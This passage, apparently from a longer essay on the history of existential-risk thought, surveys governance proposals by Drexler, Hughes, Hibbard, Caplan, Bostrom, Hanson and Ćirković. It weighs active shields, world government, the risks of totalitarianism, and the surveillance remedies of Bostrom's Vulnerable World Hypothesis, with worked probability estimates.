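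Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder explain why such a defence might work in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). One might expect that only exponentially multiplying robots could defeat exponentially multiplying replicators. But a cleanup robot spends most of its time searching, and it finds replicators faster when there are more of them. Suppose there are R replicators, each of which makes copies at rate g. There are also C cleanup robots, each of which destroys replicators at a rate of kR. Then

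change in R per unit of time = gR − kCR = (g − kC)R

The replicators die out if kC is greater than g, however many there are at the start, so a fixed number of robots can be enough. The calculation does not hold in a dense swarm, where the robots would no longer need to search and would be limited by how fast they can destroy each replicator. They could then fall behind, which supports Drexler's wish to have the shields in place before an outbreak. The calculation is less reassuring about an intelligent enemy, who would design replicators that hide from the robots or attack them.

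Phoenix and Treder considered Drexler's most famous warning, about an accident with free-roaming replicators, out of date. Engineers had since worked out that small factories would make better products, so nobody would need to build the kind of replicator that could cause such an accident. Phoenix and Treder were more worried about war and dictatorship, and noted that attempts to prevent one might lead to the other. They thought several powers could coexist if defence was easy, even if some were unreliable, but that people would be tempted to concentrate power in a few hands if attack was easier. They thought the small factories might arrive before 2020 if a large programme began around 2010, but nobody has yet built one.

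A writer for Nanotechnology Now (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal" but had struggled to find an alternative. One concern is that a system able to destroy replicators anywhere must have machines nearly everywhere, and whoever could reprogram them would have the power Drexler feared in a state. The Foresight Institute has continued to discuss the idea in *Defend Against Physical Threats*, whose subtitle, "Multipolar Active Shields", links it to a world of many independent powers.

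Drexler also accepted more ordinary regulation. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, another chapter of the 1991 book, divides molecular machines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device passed a regulatory inspection, special-purpose machines could make it cheaply, and the public could have the products it wanted without anyone breaking the safety rules.

In an article on the Terasem Journals website, Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and satellite entrepreneur, proposed an alternative that included every country from the start. It was a treaty body called IntelRep, in which each member would own at least a small share, receive training and earn a return from the sale of self-replicating products. Members would enforce the rules at home. She wanted the World Transhumanist Association and the Extropy Institute to help draft the treaty. Sharing the profits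 gives poor countries a reason to join, but it may not be enough for a country that hopes to dominate the others.

### Hughes on the dangers of too little government

James Hughes thought the people around him worried too much about governments and too little about the lack of them. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, delivered shortly after Barack Obama's election, Hughes (2008) told an audience concerned with catastrophic risk that there was a "strong libertarian bias in this community". He had argued for world government in a college application essay in 1978 and had never really changed his mind.

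Hughes's example of the bias was Anders Sandberg's remark that morning that "the risks of government are quite severe". The remark is weak evidence of libertarianism, since people of any politics can fear a bad government. But Hughes was also describing a common mistake, in which people readily notice the harm that governments do and overlook the harm that happens because no government acts.

Hughes illustrated this by claiming that even the worst excesses of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than the lack of a government affects the average Somali. He offered no figures, and the claim is hard to accept. Bryan Caplan, in his own chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, puts the number of civilians killed by the Soviet regime at about 20 million. Somalis could also flee, whereas Soviet citizens found it very hard to leave. Hughes added that he wasn't presenting totalitarianism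 and anarchy as the only options. His main claim was that the lack of effective global governance already does more harm than such governance would risk, and this doesn't depend on Somalia being worse than Stalin's Russia.

Hughes wanted to give international institutions more money and power. Countries owed the United Nations about $5 billion. The United States owed about $2 billion of that, roughly 0.2% of what he estimated it had just spent on the financial crisis. To give the UN a steadier income, he suggested a tax on international currency transactions, known as a Tobin tax. He also wanted a standing UN army to replace peacekeepers borrowed from national armies, because he blamed some of the peacekeepers' misconduct on poor training and the lack of uniform discipline. He wanted Interpol to have a wider mandate and hunt terrorists more aggressively, and international law enforcement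 to pursue people who broke treaties on nanotechnology or biological weapons.

Hughes's most detailed proposal concerned synthetic biology. He said that inspectors can detect nuclear facilities from space, but that someone might build a biological weapon in a small room. He therefore wanted to license users of DNA printers and similar equipment, and to give each machine a GPS code so that authorities could track it anywhere in the world. He credited the geneticist George Church and the National Academy of Sciences with proposals of this kind.

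Existing agreements frustrated him because they had the right aims but no means of enforcement. The UN's Hyogo Framework set out how countries should prepare for disasters, but with "absolutely no enforcement". After China tried to conceal its SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization asked countries to report outbreaks within 24 hours, but it couldn't punish those that didn't.

Hughes discussed AI last, with Yudkowsky as his example. He said that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses, covered supercomputers and expert systems. He argued that if "Eliezer in his wisdom cooks up some kind of supercomputer", the United States and the world had a right to stop him from exporting it to North Korea. Hughes wanted liberal democracies to keep control of such a machine, which is close to what Drexler had wanted for assemblers.

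Export controls would do little about the danger Yudkowsky had in mind, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be just as deadly if it never left California. The Wassenaar Arrangement also lets each member government decide which exports to allow, a weakness Hughes complained of elsewhere. But Hughes did show that governments already claimed authority over advanced software, so a private institute that hoped to build a machine to run the Solar System would have to deal with them.

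Hughes's earlier essay, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), proposed a single regulatory regime to make genetic, molecular and information technologies safe and spread them fairly. The campaign group ETC had called for a halt to all nanotechnology research until the safety questions were settled. Hughes's regime would let research continue, so it was a compromise between a ban and a free market.

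### Hibbard's political movement for safe AI

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, recommended Hughes's essay when it appeared. He had been making a similar case about AI since the early 2000s. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that Yudkowsky's institute was neglecting politics. A small group might learn to design a safe machine, but wealthy companies and governments would still be free to build machines that served their own interests. Hibbard therefore wanted governments to regulate AI. He thought this would take a broad political movement, like those that won consumer safety and environmental laws.

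*The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's annotated list of his own writings, shows that he held steadily to this view. In 2005 he wrote that humanity must exercise "collective, democratic control" over the technology of mind. The next year he complained that the Singularity Summit should have included someone in favour of "regulating, but not banning, AI". He also thought regulation could protect research. In 2008 he quoted an account of a talk by the geneticist Craig Venter, who blamed the troubles of genetically modified crops on irrational opposition as well as too little openness and regulation. Hibbard thought AI could avoid similar troubles if the public had a say from the start.

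Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that politicians would demand whatever safeguards sounded best, and Hibbard's movement could produce bad rules. But a safe design doesn't restrain people who choose a different one, so relying on a careful research team works only if that team finishes first and can stop the others. Hibbard's plan also has a gap, because voters in one country can't regulate a laboratory in another. Drexler had raised this problem, and Hughes proposed a global regime to solve it.

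Despite the disagreement, Hibbard won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at a conference on general AI in December 2012, and he became a research associate at the institute. His later campaigning was mostly about transparency. In 2016 he started a petition for open AI development and answered critics who feared that publishing the methods would help people with bad intentions. He also wrote that year that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

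### Caplan on a dictatorship without rivals

Caplan, the economist who criticised Hanson's *Age of Em*, thought plans like Hughes's could themselves cause a catastrophe. His chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", asks whether a totalitarian government could last. He calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature and control almost every part of life. Ordinary dictatorships are less ambitious and have often lasted a long time.

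The main totalitarian regimes didn't last, but Caplan thinks this was partly luck. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but Hitler had faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions of their people starved. In Caplan's words, "These systems were most stable when their performance was worst." Caplan (2007) had already argued in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that the threat of revolution does little to restrain dictators.

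In the Soviet Union and China, the change came from new leaders. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let farmers work largely for themselves, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan argues that these leaders still had ways to keep the old system going but were no longer willing to sacrifice the lives and wealth it required. He thinks this was mainly because they could see how much richer and happier people were in freer countries. High officials saw this most clearly because they were the most likely to travel.

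Rival countries can threaten a totalitarian regime by conquering it or by making its next generation of leaders lose faith. The regime could keep those leaders loyal by cutting off contact with the outside world, as Albania and North Korea did. But it would then stop learning from other countries, fall behind them, and might eventually become too weak to resist an invasion.

A totalitarian world government would face neither threat. It could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its leaders would have no existing example of a better society. Bostrom had also listed the lack of neighbours among the dangers of a bad singleton. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states might be nearly as stable as one, provided no free country remained for comparison.

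Caplan suggests that new technology could also help a regime with succession. It might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the ruling party, or extend its leader's life so that it never needed a successor. He expects better surveillance of the public to matter much less, because ordinary dissidents were never the main threat.

Caplan thinks world government would come about peacefully and democratically rather than by conquest, much as European countries have given up some of their sovereignty to the European Union. A global environmental agency, for instance, would need influence over so much of the economy that it could grow into a political union. That union might later turn totalitarian, when nobody outside was left to resist it. He would rather preserve competition between governments, which gives them a reason to treat people well and shows which policies work.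 The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* likewise argues that people can't "vote with their feet" against a government that rules everywhere.

In correspondence, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. He also thought that a country with a sudden lead in AI or nanotechnology might take over the world without anyone's consent. Caplan answered that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that to happen. His reply depends on whether a leading project could keep its secrets, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about. If it could, independent countries would offer much less protection than Caplan supposes.

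### What Caplan's estimates mean

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He also says how his estimate would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
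| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers are a well-read economist's personal estimates, and Caplan admits that he is guessing. Nobody can count how often world governments turn totalitarian, and he treats even the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point, because the events were so interconnected. He gives numbers because "serious" can mean almost anything, and because a person who states a probability can be held to it. The comparison between conditions is the most useful part. He thinks political unification matters far more than genetic technology, since in his estimates going from many countries to one multiplies the risk by 250.

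Stating numbers also makes it possible to check whether they fit together. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the total risk is only 5%, then

P(one country) ≤ 5% ÷ 25% = 20%

Yet Caplan writes elsewhere in the chapter that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, the total risk should be above 12.5%. He might reply that a world government could leave its members nominally independent, as the European Union does, but then the number of countries would be a poor measure of the danger.

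The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites Caplan's chapter in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. It puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, but calls its calculation highly simplified and very uncertain. Caplan's estimate was higher, but he didn't seem alarmed by it. He wrote in a post on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. He thought the scenario was worth thinking about from the perspective of world history, but that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously.

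### Weak institutions now, strong ones later

Hughes had also written a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He didn't mention Caplan in his talk, but he asked his audience to stop indulging their fear of "hypothetical totalitarianism". He thought it absurd to worry that a government in The Hague would soon be "sticking wires in all of our heads" when the world couldn't stop the killing in Darfur or find $2 billion for sanitation that would save millions of children.

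Caplan would agree about the near future, since he says world government is hardly a realistic threat today. But Hughes wanted to end the weakness that made these institutions safe. The UN depends on its members for money and soldiers, so they can restrain it by withholding them. A currency tax and a standing army would remove much of that restraint. Hughes estimated that between a quarter and a half of the world's people lived under authoritarian governments, and a representative global body would have to include those governments. He wanted to democratise them, but he didn't say the UN should wait until then to get an army.

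A reader named Herb Kahler offered a better defence of Hughes's position when Caplan previewed the chapter on Econlib (2005). Kahler argued that if world government is coming anyway, people should plan a democratic one with divided powers instead of letting an empire form by accident. He added that a global despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for seizing more power. Another reader replied that governments already ignore constitutions and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Kahler's argument is good if world government is inevitable, but people who can still choose between one government and many have less reason to accept the risk.

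Caplan's argument has a different weakness. He explains why a single world state would be dangerous but says much less about the steps towards one. Licences for DNA printers wouldn't reduce the number of countries, and we can't tell from his estimates how much they would add to the risk. The agreement to limit CFCs didn't bring a world government noticeably closer. He writes that history shows "moderation and inaction are underrated", but his examples are mostly about poverty. A country that does nothing may slowly grow rich, but it won't get the same chance with an engineered plague.

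Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. On his figures, moving from the present number of countries to one would raise the risk of totalitarianism by about 25 percentage points. If lasting totalitarianism is as bad as extinction, a world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least that much to be worthwhile. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone might therefore accept a world government, but someone who puts the danger at 5% shouldn't, even if it would remove that danger completely.

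Drexler, whose more recent research has focused on AI risk (EA Forum, *Eric Drexler*), has since looked for a way to get security without centralising so much power. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes "structured transparency", which means designing monitoring systems to reveal only the information that everyone has agreed to share. A tracked DNA printer, for example, might report an order for a dangerous virus and nothing else about its owner's work. States could use similar systems to prove they were keeping an arms agreement without exposing other secrets. This would answer part of Caplan's worry, because an agency that knows less about people has less power over them. But the systems would have to be reliable and hard to alter, and a government strong enough to enforce the agreement might also be strong enough to change what the machines report.

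## Bostrom on preventive policing and surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, released as a draft in 2018 and published in *Global Policy* in November 2019, considers what would happen if almost anyone could cause a catastrophe with ordinary household materials. A DNA printer that reports orders for dangerous viruses would help if a catastrophe required special equipment, but Bostrom argued that if household materials were enough, civilisation might survive only with constant surveillance of everyone and an authority able to overrule any state. The paper is among the hardest of these writers' texts to reconcile with the libertarian reading, and critics have accused Bostrom of making a case for authoritarian government.

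### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

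Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could have closed every physics department, but the closures would have made people curious, and some would have worked out the secret. It could also have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some.

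Bostrom expects that many cities would then have been destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen. In his optimistic version, the survivors give up glass and electricity and live under strict surveillance, and the authorities might execute people on the spot for having banned materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion of today's eight billion people), or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because even people who distrust surveillance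 would presumably accept much more of it to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions.

The semi-anarchic default condition is the world as it is now, and Bostrom describes it by three features:

- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose it.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
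- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

In his 2004 paper on evolution, Bostrom worried about the lack of an authority above states. Here he adds that states have too little control over the people inside them.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

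In the "easy nukes" history, too many people become able to cause mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. A technology that was harder to use could still devastate civilisation if each use did more damage. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

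Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario involves powerful states with ordinary motives. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could hide nuclear missiles in submarines and retaliate after an attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect. The side that attacked first would have survived fairly well while the other was annihilated, so even a government that wanted peace might have attacked for fear of being attacked first. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could create similar pressure, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

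In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Nobody could cause such a disaster alone, but billions of people each gain a little from driving cars or burning fuel, and their combined emissions would cause it.

In Bostrom's last scenario, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment accidentally starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

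### Why policing and governance do different jobs

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. He would rather slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. This may provide more time, but it won't solve the problem if destruction remains much easier than protection.

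Changing motives would help even less with easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation, and the number could be one or several thousand. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering four powers of ten. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if the number needed lies between the new size and the old one, and the chance of that is

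log₁₀2 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.5%

Bostrom is more hopeful about making a few powerful states less hostile to one another. But in the global warming scenario, he suspects that half the world's population would do the harmful thing to save even 1% of their income. If people became twice as altruistic and refused to do it for less than 2%, disaster would still follow if the harmful technology saved them more.

Preventive policing is the most general answer to easy nukes, but it would have to be extremely reliable if one attack could kill billions. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed. For a 99% chance that nobody succeeded, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. Far more misses would be tolerable if each attack destroyed a single city.

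Policing at home would do little to prevent a safe first strike, because a government in full control of its own citizens can still attack another country. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting people. Only a global institution strong enough to ban the attack, inspect every country and enforce the ban would reliably solve the problem. Worse global warming would also require such an institution, so that no country could profit by polluting while others cut their emissions. But it wouldn't require constant surveillance, since governments can punish polluters afterwards and the world can tolerate a few who go unpunished.

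| Vulnerability | Source of the danger | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | A few people who want destruction | Preventive policing everywhere, with global governance if any state refuses |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | Powerful states with strong reasons to attack | Global governance |
| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | A great many people who each do a little harm | National regulation, with global governance to make every state take part |
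| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | A mistake that nobody intends | More caution, provided nobody else rushes ahead |

A germ that any small group could make would require both policing and global governance. If one country failed to watch its citizens, someone there could kill billions of people elsewhere. Bostrom writes that a state that refused to watch them because its constitution protected privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it was otherwise well run. This argument comes closest to what worries his critics, because it would give other countries grounds to override a free country's decision to stay free.

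He also writes that with effective global governance, the solution to the problem of a safe first strike "becomes trivial", because the governing institution can prohibit such a strike. Critics reply that a government with the power to do something useful won't necessarily do it. For example, economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, but most rich countries still pay them. Bostrom avoids this objection only if "effective" means wise and well intentioned as well as strong, and he doesn't explain how to create such an institution.

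### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software interprets the wearer's activity. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and may ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, while other people and programs watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the different ways people could use such a system.

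Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have the system for less than 1% of global GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes, "if the system works as advertised". But the savings would be much smaller if governments also used it against dissidents, or if people became too cautious to say anything original, possibilities he lists among the dangers.

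Bostrom also discusses locking people up before they do anything. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters in the world, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He is predicting what frightened voters would accept, and doesn't say they would be right.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a clear danger before building such a system, because it would take many years to build and a warning might come only hours or days ahead. For example, a laboratory could publish a result that looks harmless, and a blogger could then explain how to turn it into a weapon. Bostrom also doesn't expect countries to agree quickly once they see a threat. They lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades and spent well over $10 trillion on the weapons, but disarmed only partly.

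One solution would be to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that someone might switch it on. He quotes a 2013 warning about compulsory home cameras that the authorities may activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when worse people took office. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's use, along with the structured transparency that Drexler later discussed. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That could be true, but a government could use the same argument to justify creating almost any emergency power in advance.

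### Advocacy or analysis?

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that his argument gives "a pro tanto reason" (one that other reasons may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He offers "no judgment" on whether these measures would be good overall, and he does not say that governments should introduce freedom tags.

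Bostrom does recommend some milder measures, including better tracking of biological materials and equipment, more background checks for people who work in certain laboratories, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. He would also have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. These proposals resemble Hughes's licences for DNA printers, and someone could support them without wanting a world government or a requirement that everyone wear a camera.

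Critics think Bostrom's caveats are insufficient. They point out that he published in a policy journal and opened with a box of "policy implications", which says that a general defence against inventions like easy nukes would require real-time worldwide surveillance. He ends by advising anyone who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there "may be the only way" to give civilisation general protection. His popular essay in the magazine *Aeon* ends with nearly the same advice, and critics say he made turnkey totalitarianism the main topic of interviews. They worry that politicians will remember the surveillance without the conditions, and that an authoritarian state could take over any such system.

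Defenders answer that it is a misreading, and sometimes a deliberate one, to say that Bostrom wants universal surveillance now. He wrote about what would follow if a certain kind of technology exists, and he warned that a world government captured by a bad ideology could end political progress.

The defenders are right about the text, but Bostrom invites the misreading by explaining the benefits of policing and governance at length while saying "almost nothing about the potential downsides", on the grounds that people already know them. He lists the downsides in about a paragraph. He also writes that, as far as this argument goes, it would be enough if one superpower became dominant and could impose its will in an emergency. He is describing the minimum that would stop a catastrophe, but that will not reassure a reader who fears dictatorship.

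Some critics also deny that surveillance would be necessary, since cheap vaccines or good masks might stop an engineered plague. Defenders reply that such a plague wouldn't be a black ball, because a black ball by definition devastates civilisation unless something like policing prevents it. This reply works, but it makes the need for extraordinary controls partly a matter of definition, and the question becomes how likely such a technology is. Bostrom says that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable. Even a real black ball might therefore justify surveillance for only a few years, though the people running it might not want to give it up.

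Bostrom says the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 10% chance and thinks universal surveillance with a world authority would prevent half of the resulting disasters. The system would then reduce the risk of devastation by five percentage points, far less than the rise in the risk of lasting tyranny that Caplan's estimates imply for a single world state. Bostrom gives no numbers of his own for either risk, so no one can determine from his paper whether to build the system.

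### Hanson's demand for evidence

Hanson responded to Bostrom's draft in November 2018 in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis," a post on Overcoming Bias. He called himself a big fan of Bostrom but noted that Bostrom has a habit of finding future problems that more governance could solve. Hanson did not object to looking for unnoticed benefits of governance, but he thought people should look just as hard for its unknown harms. The well-known dangers of government come from governments that ruled part of the world for a limited time, so a permanent world authority with total surveillance could pose quite different ones.

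Hanson also doubted that individuals were becoming more destructive. Many people in technology said they were, citing guns, germs, aircraft and computer hacking, but he had never seen a data series showing the trend for any of these. He later added a 2012 claim by the writer Kevin Kelly that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Sandberg, whose measure of weapon lethality rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons came out about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

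This evidence counts against the idea that the world is becoming steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's urn argument, because a single black ball could destroy civilization, and the data might look flat until someone drew it. Measures based on what weapons cost can also mislead. A reader pointed out that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build, and claimed that many nuclear weapons were left unguarded after the Soviet Union collapsed.

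Hanson's other worry was that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing a law to fit an extreme case, and he thought policy for the future could go wrong in the same way. People can imagine unlikely disasters that more government would prevent and others that it would cause, and it is very hard to weigh one against the other. He added that existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly and gave the response to extreme fears about nanotechnology as an example. Caplan had already warned on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doom might become the excuse for a world government.

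However, ignoring extreme cases would be a poor rule when one of them could kill over a billion people, and Hanson didn't propose it. He suggested prioritizing work on making governments function better, so that people could have the benefits of governance without the harm, and said he had worked on this for decades.

### Could a world government destroy itself?

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warns that a world government could destroy civilisation, one of the less familiar dangers. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time that mood is suicidal. To live to 83, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A government with the power to end civilisation would likewise have to avoid turning self-destructive for as long as it existed. His definition of suicide includes destruction that results indirectly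 from delusion or a refusal to listen to reason.

If the chance of such a turn is p in each period, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ. Hanson wants civilisation to last for trillions of years. He says that if the mood of a universal government could change every second, lasting one trillion years would take about 10²⁰ safe moods in a row. For even a 50% chance of that, p would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻²¹.

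One reader asked why anyone would build a machine that let a person destroy the world in a second, since a world government would have no rival to deter. The reader suggested yearly periods instead and borrowed the human suicide rate of 13.42 per 100,000 people a year. That rate illustrates how a small risk adds up, though it is not evidence about governments.

| Years | Chance that the world government has not destroyed civilisation |
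|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 100 | 98.7% |
| 10,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.00015% |

Hanson thinks competition solves the problem. If one of many powers destroys itself, others take over its territory and resources, so the powers that remain are those that didn't choose to destroy themselves. Suppose there are ten independent states, each with the same yearly risk as in the table. If each can destroy only itself, and others take its place within a year, civilisation ends only if all ten collapse in the same year, which is practically impossible.

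But if each of the ten can destroy everyone, the yearly risk is about ten times higher, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years falls from 26% to 0.00015%. Another reader made this point without the numbers, suggesting that a world government might be safer because fewer people would have such weapons. Hanson's argument is therefore strong if disasters stay local. Bostrom's black balls are technologies whose damage spreads, so each additional independent power increases the risk to everyone. Yudkowsky wanted one superintelligence instead of many for a similar reason.

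The same reader objected that institutions resist sudden swings. In the United States, for example, a new mood may have to last about four years before its supporters control Congress. Opinion also tends to shift gradually and meet resistance, so it rarely jumps between extremes. A well-designed government could therefore have a far smaller p than Hanson's comparison with a moody individual suggests.

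This objection works well against a brief fit of madness, but less well against a mistake that grows slowly. A government could become more rigid or more deluded over decades, and elections might not help if most voters made the same mistake. Even a low risk adds up over time if it stays constant, so the risk has to keep falling. For example, if it is 1% in the first century and halves in each century after that, the total never exceeds 2%. A world government might reduce its risk by learning from experience, but it would have no other states left to learn from.

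Hanson's tentative best guess for the largest danger still ahead of us is central suicide, in which a central authority makes a decision that destroys its own civilisation. He thinks this may also have ended alien civilisations. He and Bostrom both fear that one bad decision could destroy everything, but Bostrom worries that nobody will stop an individual or state from making it, while Hanson worries that nobody will be left if a central authority makes it.

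### Ćirković's two additions

Milan Ćirković, the Belgrade astronomer who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, later proposed two measures that wouldn't need a surveillance state. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he presents them as additions to Bostrom's framework, not as a refutation.

The first measure is to look inside Bostrom's urn of possible inventions. Ćirković thinks Bostrom treats invention as too random, because technologies depend on one another. Researchers could map these links, as strategy games show which inventions a player needs before unlocking the next. They could then mark the dangerous branches and perhaps avoid them. Ćirković compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands what each group of parts does.

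Ćirković is a little unfair to Bostrom, who suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour and strings that connect them. But Bostrom doesn't develop the idea into a research programme, while Ćirković lists some forecasting methods that people could start with. He admits the task may be extremely complex. A good map might also be dangerous, since it would show terrorists where to look, and Bostrom notes that studying risks can increase them in this way.

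Ćirković's second measure is to reduce the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism. He argues that Bostrom says too little about what turns people into destroyers, and that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but Ćirković also cites scholars who have written about the morbid side of totalitarian movements.

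If he is right, oppressive surveillance could drive some people to attempt the attacks it is meant to prevent. If a system stopped 90% of attacks but made ten times as many people attempt them, just as many would succeed. The effect would have to be very large to outweigh a system that stopped nearly everyone. But by Bostrom's reasoning, a technology that lets one person kill billions leaves almost no room for error, so even a modest increase in the number of people trying could matter.

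## Does the range of proposals refute the libertarian reading?

Someone who read only Hanson's essay on uploads might easily accept the libertarian reading, but Bostrom's writing on freedom tags, read alone, might suggest that the early field was authoritarian, as some of his critics think. Whether the range of proposals refutes the libertarian reading depends on what its supporters claim, which varies.

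### What the critics argue

Gleiberman's version is historical. She thinks transhumanism began as a libertarian movement and changed its public image in the late 1990s while keeping its goals. Part of her evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which Hughes argued that transhumanists would win more support if they focused on safety and committed to fairness. He wanted them to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must make new technologies safe and distribute them equitably.

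She also describes a tactic called inoculation, in which people admit the flaws of their own project early to protect it from later attacks. She thinks warnings about existential risk did this for transhumanism. The surviving goals she lists include superintelligent AI, space colonisation, prediction markets, cryptocurrencies and charter cities (new cities with their own laws). Libertarians tend to like the last three, so her list gives some support to the idea that a market-friendly outlook outlasted the Extropians.

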